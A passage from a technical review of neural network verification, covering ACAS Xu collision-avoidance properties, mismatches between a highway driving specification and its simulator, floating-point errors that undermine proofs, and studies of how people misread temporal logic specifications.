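The networks were an early prototype. Julian and colleagues wanted a low probability of near mid-air collisions with few alerts and few reversals of advice, and never aimed for zero collisions. No controller can avoid every collision if the intruder is faster and turns towards the ownship. The published encounters are also extreme. In the second, the ownship flies at 78 miles per hour and the intruder at 750, close to the speed of sound. Bak and Tran drew their random encounters evenly from the whole input range, so one collision in 88,000 is not an estimate of the collision rate in real traffic.

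A low average risk is a fair answer to the claim that the system is useless, but it does not excuse a collision that the ownship would have avoided without the system. The average can be low despite such collisions if the system prevents many more than it causes, much as completed trips can outweigh a crash in a reward function. An intermediate requirement would be that the system never causes a collision that straight flight would have avoided. This requirement compares two trajectories from the same starting point, one with the system and one without. If the intruder flies straight, a short formula gives the outcome of the trajectory without the system, so the comparison should add little work for a verifier.

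### Properties of whole encounters

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, proposes ten other trajectory properties for the same networks. Each describes two aircraft at the same altitude whose speeds and headings would lead to a collision if both flew straight. In one, they fly towards each other at 600 feet per second from 120,000 feet apart. In another, the ownship catches up with an intruder that flies at 60 feet per second. The ownship's initial position may vary by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other. All ten properties require that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other.

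Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten properties. The properties include the equations of motion and the switching between networks, since each advisory determines which network runs next. When the two aircraft are at the same altitude, the system uses five of the 45 networks. nnenum took 172 seconds per property on average, and NNV took about 39 hours. In two of the ten encounters, the tools' simulations gave different advisories at one step and then followed different paths, but both paths were safe. The model issues an advisory every two seconds, whereas Bak and Tran's model issues one every second.

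The ten proofs do not contradict Bak and Tran's collisions, because each property fixes both speeds and the intruder's heading at exact values. Only one property has an ownship slower than 200 feet per second, and its intruder flies at 200. None resembles the encounter in which an intruder approaches from behind at ten times the ownship's speed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend to cover every situation. The ten properties cover a zero share of all initial states, which is even less than property 3 covers, although each one checks the outcome that matters.

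Sheikhi and Bak designed eight benchmarks that progress towards full coverage. The first varies only the intruder's initial position, and the eighth varies the position, both speeds and the intruder's heading over their full ranges. Of a million random simulations of the eighth benchmark at the same altitude, 8 ended in a collision. The rate was 50 to 75 times as high, depending on the turn, if the intruder turned steadily instead of flying straight. Further variants add position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, or a detailed model of an F-16 fighter.

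Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools of 2023 could not solve the eighth benchmark. But the simulations have already found that these networks violate the requirement, so the remaining task is to find the largest set of initial states for which it holds. That set must exclude states in which no advice can prevent a collision, as in the encounters of property 3, because no controller can satisfy a specification that includes them. Teuber and colleagues point out that tools for computing reachable sets make approximation errors at this boundary, which force them either to leave out states from which a controller could still avoid a collision or to permit actions that lead to states from which it cannot.

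Researchers still use the single-decision properties to compare verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included all ten, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) used property 2. The 2026 paper says property 2 forbids "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, but the original only forbids it from being the worst. A network that satisfied the 2026 wording would have to order turns because of distant, much slower aircraft. This difference may not matter when comparing running times, but the 2026 wording would be wrong as a safety requirement.

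### Local robustness as a substitute

With local robustness, an engineer doesn't have to write such properties by hand. But for a controller like ACAS Xu, a failure of local robustness may be harmless. The network has to switch from one advisory to another somewhere, and near each switch a small change in the input changes the advisory. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that experts on the system considered such violations border cases of little interest.

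A robustness check can also miss a serious fault. In Bak and Tran's fourth encounter, the network gave opposite advice for two almost identical positions behind the ownship. Those positions are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A robustness check compares only inputs that are numerically close, so it would never compare these two.

A robustness property can also cover too small a region to include new inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) criticises the practice of using data as the specification, in which a network counts as correct if it gives the right answer close to each known example. The paper measures the distance between two images of handwritten digits as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One test image of the digit 1 was 0.53 away from the nearest training image, but changing that training image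 by only 0.2 made the network read it as an 8. The region around the training image in which the network is provably right must therefore end before 0.2, so it cannot reach the test image. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, less than the distance between any two images of the same digit.

This is less of a problem for the ACAS Xu networks, because their training data form a dense grid, but covering their inputs this way would still take many checks. Katz and colleagues tested several radii, including 0.025. A box of that radius is 0.05 wide in each of the five inputs, so it covers $0.05^5$ of the input space, and covering the inputs of a single network takes 3.2 million boxes. Every box that contains a switch between advisories will fail the check.

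Geng and colleagues propose replacing distance with the network's internal activity. For each digit, they record which units are active, and which are inactive, in at least 99 percent of its training images. The property requires the network to recognise the digit in every input that produces this pattern. They proved this for the digit 1 over all possible images, and the pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84 percent). By their count, neighbourhoods around the training images covered none of them.

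An activation pattern covers more inputs, but it comes from the network being checked, so any error the network learned in training can become part of its specification. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches the verified pattern for 1, although the image is ambiguous even to people. The problem is harder for a controller, because a pattern shared by most "clear of conflict" decisions only describes when the network gives that advice. An engineer would still need the equations of motion to find out whether the advice is safe.

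## What happens when the specification does not match the system?

A safety proof covers only the plant described in its specification, which may differ from the one the network controls. In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues proved a written specification safe, then found that the simulator used for training followed different rules.

### The written specification

The task came from ABZ, a conference on formal methods. Its 2025 case study supplied a specification document, a configuration of the open-source simulator highway-env and several trained networks. In the single-lane version, a network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others, and outputs a command to brake, idle or accelerate.

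The document leaves some quantities open within limits. The network's car makes a decision at least every $T$ seconds. When it brakes, it slows by at least $b$ and at most $B$ metres per second every second. The car ahead can change its acceleration at any moment, and the worst it can do is brake at $B$. Let $x$ and $v$ be the position and speed of the network's car, $x_o$ and $v_o$ those of the car ahead, and $L$ the length of a car. Braking now is certain to prevent a collision if

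$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} + L \;<\; x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B}.$$

Both fractions are stopping distances, so the condition means that the cars will still be at least a car's length apart, measured between the same points on each, when both have stopped. If the network chooses an action other than braking, the left side must also account for the time until its next decision. Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second, with $b = 5$ and $T = 1$. Idling for a second adds 20 metres. Accelerating at 5 adds 45 metres, half from the distance covered in that second and half from the longer stopping distance at the higher speed.

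Prebet and colleagues proved in differential dynamic logic that a car whose controller satisfies these conditions never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. The proof holds for any values of the constants, even if reaction times and braking forces vary within their limits during the trip. It does not cover starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable.

### What the simulator did instead

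In the document, "brake" always slows a moving car. The supplied networks used a highway-env setting in which each action raises or lowers a target speed in steps of 5 metres per second, while a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the target is 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, and the car still accelerates. A verifier can't detect this, because it checks only which of three outputs has the highest score.

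The proof therefore did not apply to the supplied networks. Prebet and colleagues trained a new one with another setting, in which the actions set the acceleration directly. That setting can also go wrong, because it takes only two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user enters a list of the three intended values, the simulator spreads the actions between the first two. With a list of −5, 0 and 5, the car could never accelerate, and the simulator would not give an error message.

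The simulator also gave the network's car full braking force every time, although the document guarantees only the minimum. Suppose the minimum braking $b$ is 3 metres per second squared, the maximum $B$ is 5, and both cars drive at 30 metres per second. The car ahead can stop in 90 metres, but the network's car may need 150, so it has to keep 60 metres more distance than it would with equal brakes. Training only with full braking does not teach the network to keep this extra distance.

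The simulator also gave the controller little opportunity to learn that the car ahead could be dangerous. Highway-env controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to understand traffic congestion, and these cars very rarely make an emergency stop. In addition, training seems to have started from only a small part of the permitted initial states.

### Counterexamples, crashes and a monitor

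The verifier NCubeV found 14,917 input regions in which the new network's action violated the specification. Prebet and colleagues then ran simulations from a representative state in each region. When the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the car ahead, they found 538 crashes, all of which the network could have avoided by braking. They found 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

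There are far fewer crashes than regions because the specification forbids any action that could lead to a collision if the car ahead behaved in the worst possible way. The car ahead does not always behave that badly, and the network makes another decision a moment later.

Prebet and colleagues also ran 1,000 random simulations from states in which braking would have been enough to avoid a crash. The car ahead braked hard, and the network's car had only the guaranteed minimum braking force. The network crashed in 996 of the simulations, although it had performed flawlessly in the simulator's default setting. The test changed both conditions at once, so it does not show how much each contributed to the crashes.

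Monitors derived from the specification prevented all of these crashes. Prebet and colleagues tested both forms described earlier, one that falls back on braking and one that picks the highest-ranked permitted action. There were no crashes in 1,000 runs with each monitor, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

The proof strictly concerns only the written model, although Prebet and colleagues call the crashes provably avoidable. The monitor that picks among the permitted actions normally intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In this simulator, that rule would have switched the monitor off in most states, so they relaxed the rule and checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also widened the speed limits in that check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the maximum. The absence of crashes is good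 experimental evidence, and it suggests the model is cautious enough to tolerate some error.

### A second network with a perfect test record

Prebet and colleagues then changed the training to address these faults. In each control round, a car in the simulator had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80 percent of runs began in states from which braking could still prevent a crash. They also simplified the task by setting the minimum braking force equal to the maximum, and reduced the network to two layers of 16 units to make verification easier.

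The new network had no crashes in 1,000 random simulations behind a braking car. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes from these regions, default simulator | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
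| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, car ahead brakes hard | 996 | 0 |

The second network has fewer regions but more crashes, so the number of regions is a poor measure of danger. The regions differ in size, and the two networks faced different assumptions about the brakes. The 1,000 random test runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The runs also cover only the starting states that the simulator tends to produce.

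Some of the crashes contradicted the proof, according to which the car could have braked safely. When Prebet and colleagues made the car brake fully from the states that had led to crashes, it still crashed in 181 cases in the default simulator and in 40 behind a braking car.

The cause was the simulator's time step. Highway-env moves cars by Euler's method, which keeps the speed at the start of each step constant until the step ends. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared should stop after 40 metres. With ten steps per second, the simulated car needs 41 metres, and with 100 steps it needs 40.1. A car that should stop half a metre behind a stationary one therefore hits it in the coarser simulation. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all of those caused by the network remained.

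### Was the model or the simulator wrong?

Prebet and colleagues consistently treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong. They justify this by citing the specification document, but acknowledge that such a document may not exist, and ask whether they should have built a different model instead of changing the network's actions. The case study includes no real car that could show whether the model or the simulator is correct.

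Where the fault lies depends on the mismatch. The model allows any braking force between the minimum and the maximum, and any behaviour of the car ahead. The simulator's full braking and gentle traffic are special cases, so the safety proof covers them. The fault there is in the training, which prepared the network for only part of what the specification allows. The two meanings of "brake" are a different kind of mismatch, because neither includes the other. If the real car has a speed controller like the simulator's, the model is wrong, and a proof about direct braking does not apply to that car. The coarse time steps also fall outside the model, but there the simulator is clearly at fault, since real cars move continuously.

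Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues found more assumptions that the document did not contain when they built a monitor for the same case study in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. They had to work out parts of the simulator's behaviour by reading its code and experimenting. They learned, for example, that the network's car cannot see beyond 200 metres, which may be less than the required safety distance. A car that drives at 40 metres per second and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared needs 267 metres to stop. Yet their monitor stays inactive when no car is visible ahead, on the grounds that it isn't needed, even though a stationary car 210 metres away would already be too close in this case.

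Their monitor also responds to a short gap with the action "slower", and they ran it with the supplied networks. If those networks had the target-speed setting that Prebet and colleagues describe, "slower" could at first accelerate the car.

Other researchers try to measure the difference between model and simulator. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network on simulator data to bound the difference, with a guarantee that also covers states outside the data. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) extend this to simulators with random behaviour. They treat the simulator as the model plus a disturbance of limited size, which may depend on the state and the action. A controller that is safe in the model despite the disturbance is then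 safe in the simulator with high confidence.

Treating the mismatch as a disturbance works for small differences, such as slightly weaker brakes. If "brake" slows the car by 5 metres per second squared in the model but the car speeds up by 5 instead, the disturbance is 10, twice the deceleration of full braking, and probably no controller could be proved safe. The guarantee also covers only the simulator, so whether it holds on the road depends on how closely the simulator resembles real driving.

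### Proofs about numbers the computer does not use

Even with a perfect model of the car, a proof over the real numbers may not hold for the network that runs, because the usual 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits and rounds after each operation. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query therefore has to use the `real` type to permit such proofs.

The spacing between these numbers grows with their size. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. The next 32-bit number after $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) is 2 higher, so adding 1 changes nothing and the result is 0. With 64-bit numbers, the result is 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting first gives 1 in both formats.

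Such errors can make a true property false. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use the function SoftSign, which some networks apply to the values of their units:

$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x| + 1}.$$

Over the real numbers, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while 15.00000286 gives only 0.93749994.

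The error starts in the denominator, where adding 1 to the second input gives 16.00000286. This is exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. The rounding makes the denominator grow too much, which outweighs the growth of the numerator. If a car's network computed its braking force this way, the rule that a smaller gap never leads to weaker braking could fail by 0.00000006. That difference is too small for a passenger to notice, but the property as written would be false, and a proof of it over the real numbers would not apply to the car's computer.

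### How often does rounding matter?

Rounding can invalidate a proof only where the property holds by less than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such places in image classifiers. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier MIPVerify only just declared the network robust around it, then found nearby images that the running network classified differently. Rounding errors differed among the five implementations of the same network they tested on processors and graphics cards, so each implementation needed its own search for counterexamples.

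MIPVerify, the verifier that Jia and Rinard targeted, itself calculates with rounded numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether an exact verifier would do better, using a formally verified program that calculates without rounding and proves robustness from an upper limit on how fast the network's scores can change. The limit overestimates the change, and the surplus might be enough to absorb the network's rounding errors.

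Murray found counterexamples for all three networks he tested, but only for input changes between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. His search found none at 0.14 to 0.3, the sizes for which people normally verify these networks. With 16-bit numbers, which some hardware uses to save time, he found counterexamples at 0.0004 to 0.009.

Larger rounding errors made the failures practical. Murray altered a digit classifier so that it adds a million to certain internal values and later cancels the effect. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a value such as 0.3 becomes 0.3125 after the addition and subtraction. The alteration lowered accuracy on the test images only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The verifier declared the altered network robust on 9,549 of 10,000 images, and Murray refuted 24 of those verdicts at the normal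 size. For a similarly altered network that recognises objects in colour photographs, he refuted 370 verdicts, or 7.9 percent. These alterations were deliberate, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. But the verifier cannot distinguish altered networks from ordinary ones, because it does not account for rounding.

Giving the verifier the right number format may not be enough, because the order of additions can also change the result. That order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run. Szász and colleagues proved that a method can bound the exact result correctly and still miss a result that the deployed network produces. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on precision or order, and every verifier they tested missed the problem in some of them.

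In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues proposed two ways to address this mismatch: verify the program that actually runs, or show that guarantees about the idealised network also hold for that program. Manino and colleagues tested the first approach by running eight verification tools for ordinary software on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average the tools answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time.

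Murray's remedy takes the second route and looks more promising. It calculates how far rounding can move the network's outputs for any input in the region, and requires the property to hold by a larger margin. The resulting program rejected every verdict he had refuted and took only milliseconds per input. On most of the networks, it proved almost as many cases as before. The method covers simple layered networks with units such as the rectified linear unit, but not smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose calculation involves rounding of its own. Murray checked the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the program is unverified Python.

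A rounding error usually only makes a controller's network switch actions slightly too early or too late. A proof for unlimited time needs more care, because one step that leaves the invariant even slightly breaks the argument for every later step. An engineer can allow for this by requiring each step to end a little inside the invariant's boundary.

### Four ways to be wrong about the system

The mismatches in this section fall into four classes, which call for different tests.

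| Mismatch | Example | A test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about the plant | Training assumes full braking force, but the car guarantees less | Compare recorded accelerations with the limits in the model |
| Wrong meaning of an action | "Brake" lowers a target speed and the car accelerates | Give each command in many different states and measure the response |
| Wrong range | The car sees 200 metres ahead but may need 267 to stop | Record the extremes of every input and compare them with the specification |
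| Wrong arithmetic | SoftSign falls where the proof says it rises | Run inputs that barely satisfy the property on the deployed hardware |

The crashes caused by the simulator's time step belong in the first class, since the simulated cars moved differently from the modelled ones. Prebet and colleagues found them by simulating actions that were safe according to the proof and investigating any crash. The same test works for other systems.

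Errors about the plant, the range or the arithmetic are often a matter of degree. An engineer can allow for them by assuming weaker brakes, covering more states or requiring a larger margin, though this makes the property harder to satisfy. These adjustments do not fix an error about what an action does. If "brake" can make the car accelerate, a longer safety distance only delays the collision, and somebody has to correct the model or the car.

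## Can people tell whether a formal property says what they mean?

Engineers can find a mismatch between a specification and a car's behaviour only if they know what the specification requires. Many researchers assume they know this, because a formula is short and every symbol in it has an exact meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes a system's behaviour interpretable to people. Three of the papers cited research on human understanding to support the claim, and none of the 25 tested it on anyone except the paper's own authors.

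### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and 13 knew formal methods well. Each participant judged 30 items from a set of 60. Each item showed a grid map and a signal temporal logic (STL) formula limiting a blue robot's paths. To win, the robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into any of the stationary red robots. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the formula wins (which makes the specification valid), no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and loses.

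The following item is invented, but it follows the rules of the game. The robot starts at home, and a red robot stands on the direct route to the flag. For 20 steps, the blue robot must stay at least two squares away from the red one. At some step it must be at the flag, and at some step it must be at home:

$$G_{[0,20]}(d_{red} \ge 2) \;\land\; F_{[0,20]}(flag) \;\land\; F_{[0,20]}(home).$$

The robot is already at home at step 0, which fulfils the formula's last condition, so a robot that walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the formula but loses. "Valid" still looks right because it is easy to picture the robot walking around its opponent, taking the flag and returning, which satisfies the formula and wins. To require the return trip, the author would have to nest the operators, for example as $F_{[0,10]}(flag \land F_{[0,10]}\,home)$.

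Participants answered correctly 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33 percent, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50 percent, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed the robot to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is the more dangerous error in a safety review, because the reviewer approves a formula that permits an accident.

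Some participants saw the raw formula, while others saw the same item as indented English text or as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. Participants still preferred the English text.

Training in formal methods helped a little. The correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the participants' ranking. The participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

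### Drawing paths before answering

The same laboratory tried to improve these results by having people work on examples instead of only reading, which is a standard teaching method. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 participants for a similar game, in which the robot had to reach a target within 30 steps and keep its distance from red players. Each participant judged ten formulas, which were longer than those in the first study, and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

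A control group only judged the formulas. The other participants first had to draw paths that satisfied the formula. They had to draw three winning paths before they could answer "valid", or one losing path before they could answer "invalid". For half of them, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the formula.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
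| Drew paths without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, with about 13 to 15 people in each group after excluding those who gave up. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the benefit of drawing paths with feedback runs from −6 to +16 percentage points.

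The overall accuracy of 65 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 45 percent, because participants chose between two answers this time instead of three. The bias towards "valid" did not reappear, and participants did about equally well on valid and invalid formulas. This may be because "valid" took more work to answer for two of the groups.

Without feedback, about a third of participants' paths violated the formula, so some participants had misread it. But when a formula was invalid, wrong answers were accompanied by correct paths more often than right answers were. These participants understood the formula well enough to draw winning paths that satisfied it, but missed the losing path that also did. One participant avoided this by first imagining a robot that wanted to get caught, then checking whether it could reach the target in time, which is much like how a verifier works.

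### Errors in reading and writing temporal logic

The games require players both to understand a formula and to work out everything it allows. Another group of researchers studied only whether people understand formulas, using ones written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL, and nobody in the audience noticed.

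*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports answers collected in four rounds over two years. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a given trace (a sequence of states) satisfied a formula. In 2020, 90 students in a university logic course wrote questions for each other, which showed the team where people disagreed. The team then gave the best questions to 57 students in 2021, then to 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and in 2022 to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

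Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later asked five more groups similar questions in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Every group made more errors when writing formulas than when reading them.

| Group | Wrong descriptions of a formula | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
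| 22 students of automated planning, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students of automated planning, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The experts at the symposium had only 15 minutes set aside for the test and no introduction to the version of the logic it used, while the planning students had attended lectures on that version, so the experts' poor result may understate their ability.

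The researchers sorted the wrong answers from 2021 and 2022 by the mistaken idea that seemed to lie behind them, in order to separate slips from misconceptions. In a final test of the categories, two people sorted the same answers independently and agreed almost completely. The table shows counts of the main errors in the last three rounds, and one answer can contain several errors.

| Misconception | In 398 written formulas | In 728 answers about traces |
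|---|---|---|
| Leaves out "always", or assumes one that is not there | 64 | 4 |
| Leaves out some other condition | 42 | 4 |
| Uses the wrong temporal operator | 25 | 0 |
| Applies a condition at the wrong step | 17 | 8 |
| Leaves out "eventually", or assumes one that is not there | 13 | 14 |
| Thinks "$x$ until $y$" allows $y$ never to happen | 2 | 40 |
| Thinks "$x$ until $y$" requires $x$ to stop when $y$ happens | 0 | 11 |

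### A missing "always"

Suppose an engineer wants a car to brake at the next step whenever the gap is small. With $s$ for "the gap is small", $b$ for "the car brakes" and $X$ for "next", the correct formula is

$$G(s \Rightarrow X\,b).$$

The most common mistake in the study was to leave out the $G$ and write only $s \Rightarrow X\,b$. In English, "whenever" already implies that the rule applies at every step. In LTL, a formula without "always" applies only to the first step. The following trace separates the two formulas:

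| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap small | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Car brakes | no | no | no | no |

The car never brakes, so it violates the intended rule from step 1 onwards. But it satisfies the shorter formula, because the gap is not small at step 0, which makes the "if" part false. A verifier could prove the shorter formula for any car that starts with a large gap, whatever the controller does afterwards.

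### "Exactly once"

The second mistake is harder to see. One question asked for a formula for a light that is on in exactly one state. For a car, the equivalent would be a rule that it starts exactly one lane change. With $c$ for "a lane change starts", a typical wrong answer has the form

$$F(c \land X\,G\,\neg c).$$

In words, a lane change eventually starts, and from the next step on no other one does. Now take a car that starts lane changes at steps 1 and 3 and none after that. The formula is true because "eventually" can refer to step 3, so the earlier lane change doesn't matter. A correct version also excludes lane changes before the chosen step:

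$$\neg c \;\,U\; (c \land X\,G\,\neg c).$$

The two-change trace breaks this formula. Only step 3 fits the part in brackets, and the "until" forbids a lane change before it.

People who make this mistake seem to read "eventually" as "the first time". Four of the 58 formulas from researchers depended on that reading, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. In the later study, 14 people wrote formulas for "exactly once" that also failed to constrain the beginning of the trace.

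### "Until" and the end of a trace

The two misconceptions about "until" rarely appeared when people wrote formulas but were common when they judged traces. Half the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 thought that "the car brakes until the gap is at least 10 metres" could be true of a car that brakes forever while the gap never reaches 10 metres. In LTL it is false, because the second condition must become true at some point.

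Everyday English contributes to the other misconception. One example in the talk *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) is a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Most listeners would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but the formula "on until at destination" allows it to keep running. A verifier would therefore accept a robot that never switches its motor off.

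Greenman and colleagues' later study added the question of what happens when a trace ends. In the finite version of LTL, "next" requires that there is a next step. A recording that ends with a small gap therefore violates $G(s \Rightarrow X\,b)$ even if the car braked throughout. A separate operator, "weak next", accepts the end of the recording. One question concerned the formula

$$G\big(red \Rightarrow X(\neg red \land X\,red)\big).$$

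A blinking light satisfies the formula on an infinite trace, but no finite trace that contains a red state can satisfy it, because the formula requires another red state two steps after each one. Seven answers missed this, including one that said a trace needed at least three states, when no finite number is enough.

Respondents also made the reverse mistake. Six wrote "eventually always green" when asked for an ordinary LTL formula for "green is on in the final state". The correct answer was that no such formula exists, because ordinary LTL is interpreted over infinite traces, which have no final state.

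### Practice, explanations and examples

Since 2022 the same researchers have turned their catalogue into a free online tutor, in which most wrong options correspond to known misconceptions. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 percent wrong. A missing or assumed "always" was again the most common problem, accounting for 29 percent of the wrong answers. This only weakly confirms the earlier counts, because the tutor mainly offers mistakes already in the catalogue and gives users more questions on the ones they have made.

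English explanations are a popular alternative, especially now that language models can write temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula covers, and also discusses drawing formulas as timelines. These may well help with symbols. But English text did not improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag study, so even if people like an explanation, we still need to test what they understand.

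In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated automatically generated specifications about as highly as the reference specifications for helping them understand a program. The ratings are evidence that the students found the specifications clear, but they can't replace a test of whether the students would notice an error.

Asking people about examples looks more promising. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, had users judge cases that some candidate formulas accept and others reject, which worked significantly better than showing them the formulas. In the LTL part, the candidates were answers from the misconception studies, and the participants knew essentially no LTL. They classified a median of 8 traces to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine. The method can only choose among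 the formulas it is given, but it also helps reveal when none fits.

### How much weight can the experiments bear?

Only 13 people in the first game study knew formal methods well, and only seven in the second rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale. The evidence on LTL is broader, but many of the students tested took the same course with the same teacher. These numbers do not show that training is useless. Siu and colleagues cite older experiments with Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did.

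The games were also artificial. Participants had just learned the rules, had no experience of how often such robots fail, and lost only a small bonus for a wrong answer. An engineer who has worked on cruise control for years might spot a bad formula immediately because its consequences look strange. But the formulas in the first study had at most 49 symbols, far fewer than a real system would need.

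The strongest objection to the experiments is that experts don't check formulas just by reading them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous traffic situations into STL. The logicians who did this work revised their drafts using a tool that evaluates formulas and generates examples, and they found it useful even for people with their background. The objection is a fair criticism of the experiments as a measure of professional practice, but it also implies that reading a formula is often not enough to check it, even for the person who wrote it.

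A program could have answered every item in the games, because "the robot wins" is easy to formalise. Siu, Hurley and their colleagues chose such a simple goal so that each item had a correct answer. It stands in for goals that nobody has written down, such as driving considerately near cyclists. A tool can supply examples for those goals, but a person still has to recognise the bad ones. A verifier will not produce a counterexample that reveals a mistake the engineer made in both the formula and the controller.

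### Are formal specifications interpretable?

Formal specifications are clearly interpretable in the sense that every formula has an exact meaning that somebody can put into words. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse this precision with being interpretable to humans. He recommended putting more work into how people see and use formal specifications, rather than abandoning them.

People with some training can usually tell whether one trace satisfies a short LTL formula. The planning students got about 2 percent of these questions wrong, and the symposium respondents got 8 percent wrong. Describing a formula in English is harder, and writing one is harder still. A safety review depends on judging whether everything a formula permits is acceptable, which is probably the hardest task of all. The available evidence does not show that people can do this reliably just by reading the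 formula.

These experiments tested temporal logic, so they provide little evidence of how well people check input-output properties of a network. Such properties have no temporal operators to misread, but mistakes can be hard to spot in their numbers, such as the bound on the heading in ACAS Xu property 3. No participant in these studies was asked to check a number like that.

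## What helps people write correct properties?

Engineers can't reliably tell what a formula permits by reading it, so most tools give them something else to examine. Some tools search a property for certain defects before the verifier runs. Others accept properties written in English, show example behaviours for the engineer to judge, or derive a first draft from data.

### Vacuous and contradictory properties

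A vacuous property holds for a trivial reason, usually because its "if" part can never be true. Suppose the specification for the car that follows another limits the closing speed $v$ to between 1 and 30 metres per second. An engineer adds the rule that the network must brake whenever the closing speed exceeds 50, thinking of kilometres per hour. The verifier then searches for an input with

$$1 \le v \le 30 \;\land\; v > 50 \;\land\; \text{output} \ne \text{brake}.$$

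The first two conditions contradict each other, so the query has no solution and the verifier reports that the rule holds. It would report the same for a network that always accelerates.

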